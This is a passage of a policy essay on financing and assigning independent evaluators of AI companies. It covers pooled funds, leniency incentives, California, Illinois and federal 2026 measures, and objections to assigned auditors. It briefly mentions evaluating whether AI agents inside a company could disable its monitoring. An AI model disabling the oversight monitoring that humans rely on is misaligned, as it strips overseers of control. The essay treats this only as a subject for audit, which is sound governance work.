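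The Health Effects Institute studies air pollution with money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's vehicle makers. Separate committees oversee and review the research, independently of the sponsors and of each other. Vehicle makers would presumably prefer findings that exhaust is harmless, so it helps to have another funder.

A government can also do the testing itself. US inspectors already work on site at nuclear plants, banks and meat producers, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Companies can pay part of the cost, as drug companies have done since 1992 through fees towards the US regulator's reviews of their trials. For AI, the harder problems are hiring staff on government salaries and getting access to models without relying on the company's goodwill.

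Applied to AI, these designs would divide the decisions roughly as follows:

| Design | Who collects the money | Who picks the evaluator | Who sets the scope | Who receives the full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-pays | Evaluator bills the company | Company | Company and evaluator | Company |
| Review ordered by a regulator | Reviewer bills the company | Regulator or company | Regulator | Regulator and company |
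| Public board over auditors | Board collects fees for its own work; auditor bills the company | Company | Law and auditing standards | Company; board can inspect the auditor's work |
| Company-funded trust | Trustees | Trustees | Trust's rules | Trustees and company |
| Joint public and industry funding | Independent institute | Institute's committee | Institute's committee | Institute, which publishes it |
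| Government testing | Government | Government agency | Agency | Agency |
| Pooled fund | Fund administrator | Allocation committee | Evaluator, subject to approval | Company and oversight body |

### A pooled fund from levy to re-check

The pooled fund is the most complete attempt to separate payment from control. Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or government money to paying evaluators directly. In Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the evaluators are independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed outside bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. An oversight body decides who qualifies as an IVO, and a fund administrator with its own governing board collects the money and hires the IVOs. The steps below follow their proposal, but the sums are illustrative.

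1. **Levy.** A public body approves a budget of $40 million, and the law requires five companies to pay in advance on a sliding scale. Two pay $12 million each, two pay $6 million and the smallest pays $4 million.
2. **Division.** The administrator sets aside $24 million for evaluations, $6 million as a protected reserve, $6 million for new methods and new evaluators, $1 million for public reporting and $3 million for running the fund.
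3. **Assignment.** The fund wants to know whether AI agents inside one company could disable its monitoring. Three IVOs submit plans priced at $1.6 million, $2.4 million and $2.9 million. An independent committee rejects the cheapest because that IVO cannot protect confidential data, and chooses the $2.4 million plan. The company may object if it can document a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it cannot choose a replacement.
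4. **Access.** The IVO's plan lists the systems, records and staff it needs, and the oversight body checks that the requests are proportionate. If the company refuses one, it must suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator settles any dispute. The IVO can report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company can't get a pass by withholding information.
5. **Payment.** The administrator pays $720,000 when the IVO finishes collecting data, $720,000 when it delivers its evidence and $960,000 for the final report. The IVO must use certified staff and follow its plan, or document and justify any changes. It earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.
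6. **Reporting.** The company and the oversight body receive the full report, and a regulator or court does too if the company has to correct something. The public gets a statement of the scope, result and limitations. The administrator sees no findings.
7. **Re-check.** The $24 million pays for ten evaluations of this size. The oversight body picks two at random, and other IVOs repeat part of the work for $300,000 each from the reserve. The remaining $5.4 million is available for investigating incidents and testing repairs, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators can veto its use.

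Under the leniency model, assignment and re-checks work better together. In the earlier example, a lenient report protected $600,000 of expected future profit from the client. Suppose the fund re-checks one evaluation in five, and a re-check exposes serious leniency three times out of four. The chance of exposure is 0.2 × 0.75 = 15 percent. If an exposed IVO loses its licence and $2.4 million in future profit, the expected cost of leniency is $360,000, which is too little to outweigh the $600,000. Once a committee assigns the work, the client can no longer offer most of that reward, and $360,000 is a strong deterrent.

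In this example, if companies kept choosing their evaluators, the fund would have to re-check more than a third of evaluations to make leniency unprofitable. A law requiring those re-checks might still be easier to pass than one requiring assigned evaluators, and the Gujarat trial suggests that re-checks can prevent much of the leniency.

One weakness of the design is that it pays an IVO to follow a plan written before the IVO has seen the company from the inside. Embedded evaluators made many of their most useful findings by following up something unexpected. Kalkar and colleagues allow exploratory work, but the oversight body must review changes to the scope or budget. It would probably be better to leave part of each budget, perhaps a fifth, for work the evaluator can choose without asking anyone.

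The proposal is also untested as a whole. Of the precedents that Kalkar and colleagues list, none combines a compulsory pool with assigned evaluators.

### Paying for new tests from the pool

If a fund paid only for audits, evaluators would soon be running outdated tests. Kalkar and colleagues therefore reserve one of their five accounts for shared methods and new entrants. This account would give time-limited grants for reusable methods, training, tests of evaluators' competence, and better ways to provide access. The people awarding the grants would have no part in licensing IVOs or assigning evaluations. Brundage and colleagues similarly want companies, governments and philanthropists to invest in research that would make the highest levels of audit assurance feasible.

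At METR's old bounty rate, the $6 million in the example would buy only 125 tasks that each take a professional 160 hours, with nothing left for checking the tasks or training anyone. But the fund could pay for tests that no company wants to buy, and it would prevent any one company from owning the questions and answers the way OpenAI owned FrontierMath's.

The results would have to be available on equal terms. If a test is secret, licensed evaluators should have equal access to it, and no company should see the questions. The choice of tests can influence what companies work on, so the fund should also publish its reasons for choosing some subjects over others, even when the tests must stay secret.

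### What the law requires so far

No US law yet creates a pool like this. In the laws, bills and voluntary agreements below, the company generally still chooses its evaluator.

| Measure | Stage in December 2026 | Duty to have an evaluation | Who chooses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law; designation rules due by 1 January 2028 | None | Company, if it wants one | Company may pay |
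| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 1 January 2028 | Yearly audit of compliance | Company | Company may pay |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in a House committee | Yearly audit; for the largest developers, also a report at least every six months | Company, from licensed IVOs for the six-monthly reports | Company may pay for the yearly audit |
| EU Code of Practice | In use by companies that sign it | External model evaluations | Company | Not stated in the clause on external evaluators |
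| White House accord | Voluntary | Independent audits | Company | Company hires the auditor |

#### State laws

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to write the rules for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The law expressly does not require any developer to hire one. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but the payment cannot depend on the results.

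A company might volunteer for an audit done to a recognised standard because the audit would be relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sued the company. Connecticut offers a similar incentive through a pilot in which the state can approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). These benefits could encourage more evaluations, but a favourable report would presumably help a company most in court, which gives it another reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

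An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law gives a narrower job to an existing agency. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports.

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires some AI developers to hire an independent auditor each year. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using over 10^26 computing operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the results. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's regime as the only one of the three main state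 regimes, alongside California's and New York's, to require an independent audit.

The company must give the auditor all the materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. But the auditor checks only whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following the company's own safety framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report and send one to the state within 30 days of receiving it. It must also explain what kind of information it removed and why.

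#### Federal bills

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have the director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation license and oversee IVOs (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)). The more developed FRONTIER Act followed in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill would require a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed IVO to assess whether their precautions against catastrophe were good enough. This group covers companies with revenue above $5 billion that spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The assessment requirement would begin a year after the government licensed the first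 IVO able to do it.

Under the bill *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), each IVO report would go to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not soften the findings before the government saw them. The department could also see the unredacted evidence and order extra assessments to check earlier findings, which resembles a skilled-person review. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then restrict the model.

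The bill also weakens these incentives by making a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the claim was for death or serious injury and the plaintiff proved willful misconduct. In the leniency model, this immunity lowers *C*, the cost of exposure, while the company's power to choose its IVO keeps *V* high. Some protection is reasonable, because a single lawsuit over a disaster could bankrupt an evaluator and few would accept that risk. But with this immunity, the bill would depend on the government using its power to order re-checks and take away licences.

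The bill would also let officials raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, more of those models will fall outside the law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended ways to update such thresholds and to replace the measure itself if necessary.

According to the sponsors' summary, the bill's limit on state regulation is aimed at state laws including Illinois's SB 315. If Congress passes the bill before 2028, the Illinois audits may never begin, though the federal audits would replace much of what Illinois requires.

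#### The EU code and the White House accord

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". This makes companies responsible for finding an evaluator instead of assigning them one.

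Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Their commitments include internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. President Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

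The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (6 December 2026). A deadline makes the promise stronger, but one this soon favours evaluators the companies already know. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding. Doing so would be an opportunity to change who picks the auditors.

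### Rules against selling advice

Even an assigned evaluator would have a conflict of interest if it sold other services to the company it assessed. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want to ban IVOs from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate, under a rule like the one for US financial auditors. They also endorse barring people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it.

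The Illinois law bars a "financial interest in the other party" but doesn't define the term or specifically ban selling advice. The term clearly covers owning shares but might not cover commercial ties like Accenture's with Anthropic. California tells its agency to consider conflicts of interest, and the FRONTIER Act would leave the definition to later regulations, so either could still produce a stricter rule.

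An auditor could still tell a company what is wrong. Illinois requires audit reports to include any recommendations for improving compliance, and the company pays nothing extra for them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the report describe each problem and the evidence that would show the company had fixed it. The company could then do the work itself or hire a different firm. A ban would exclude some large consultancies from evaluation, but it still seems worthwhile, because an evaluator that sells repairs may also end up judging its own work.

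### Objections to assigned evaluators

#### Too few evaluators and no validated methods

For many jobs, an assignment committee might have only two or three qualified candidates. Kalkar and colleagues note that the existing evaluators overlap heavily with AI company staff and often share their views about risk. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the supply further. For example, Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors.

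The pool could help by training new evaluators, and a law could phase in its requirements as their number grew. Licences could cover specific subjects, so that a small group of virologists could evaluate biological risks without being experts in cybersecurity. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract specialist work while remaining responsible for the result. These measures would take years to produce many experienced evaluators, so a fund should probably begin with a few important questions at the largest companies.

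The lack of validated methods is harder to solve with money. The FRONTIER Act would treat precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1 percent, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 10 percent the loss is $100 billion and it fails. No current test can reliably tell these two probabilities apart, so an IVO would have to base its certification on a guess.

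Kalkar and colleagues would separate the questions evaluators can already answer from those that lack a reliable method, and would require IVOs to say when no such method exists. For instance, an IVO can test whether a company's monitoring catches a planted attack, even if it can't calculate the chance of a catastrophe. They also suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work to measure their competence, as some forensic laboratories do. A law should begin with the questions evaluators can already answer and leave the overall judgement of acceptable risk to a regulator.

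#### Capture of the licensing body

If AI companies gained influence over the body that licenses evaluators, they would no longer need to influence each evaluator separately. California's law requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The agency needs the engineers' technical knowledge, but the engineers also have an interest in what the standards require. Politicians could pressure a licensing body too, to approve a favoured company or to punish a critic.

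Kalkar and colleagues would divide the power among several bodies. Lawmakers would decide which risks need evaluation, a standards body would write the criteria, and the oversight body would license evaluators without doing evaluations itself. The fund would publish its accounts after a yearly independent audit. They also suggest that a non-profit might be better protected from changes of government than an agency would be. The FRONTIER Act would add a yearly report to Congress on whether IVOs remain independent of the industry.

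Dividing power makes capture harder, but it creates many new institutions that AI companies would have to deal with. As a smaller first step, an existing regulator could choose the evaluator for a random fifth of required audits. Comparing these audits with those done by company-chosen evaluators would show how much the choice of evaluator affects the results.

#### Slower releases

Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at the leading AI companies. If assigning an evaluator took six weeks, a separate assignment for each release would take up most of that time. The fund could avoid this by approving a group of evaluators in advance and assigning one to each company for, say, two years. The evaluator could then follow the company's work continuously.

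Neither California's nor Illinois's law makes a release wait for an audit. Even the FRONTIER Act would require IVO reports only every six months, plus extra reports if earlier findings became outdated. The objection is therefore much stronger against requiring approval before release than against assigning evaluators. Some delay may also be worthwhile if an evaluator has found a serious danger.

#### Loss of voluntary trust

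All the embedded evaluations so far have depended on companies agreeing to them. METR learned about Anthropic's private estimates of its research speed partly because Anthropic was willing to share them. A company might be much less open with an evaluator it had not chosen, and might send every question through its lawyers. It could also reasonably worry about showing its most valuable secrets to people who also work with competitors.

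A right of access would help with the second worry if it came with vetting, secure rooms and penalties for leaks. It would do less to make staff speak openly, and evaluators usually need willing staff to tell them which documents to demand. Reporting "insufficient evidence" would put pressure on an uncooperative company, but the public would learn little about the model.

Companies could therefore keep inviting evaluators they trust, as long as those evaluations did not satisfy the legal requirement. The assigned evaluator could read the invited evaluators' reports and re-run some of their tests. This would cost more than either arrangement alone, but it would preserve the access METR has gained and give the public a second opinion from someone the company did not choose.
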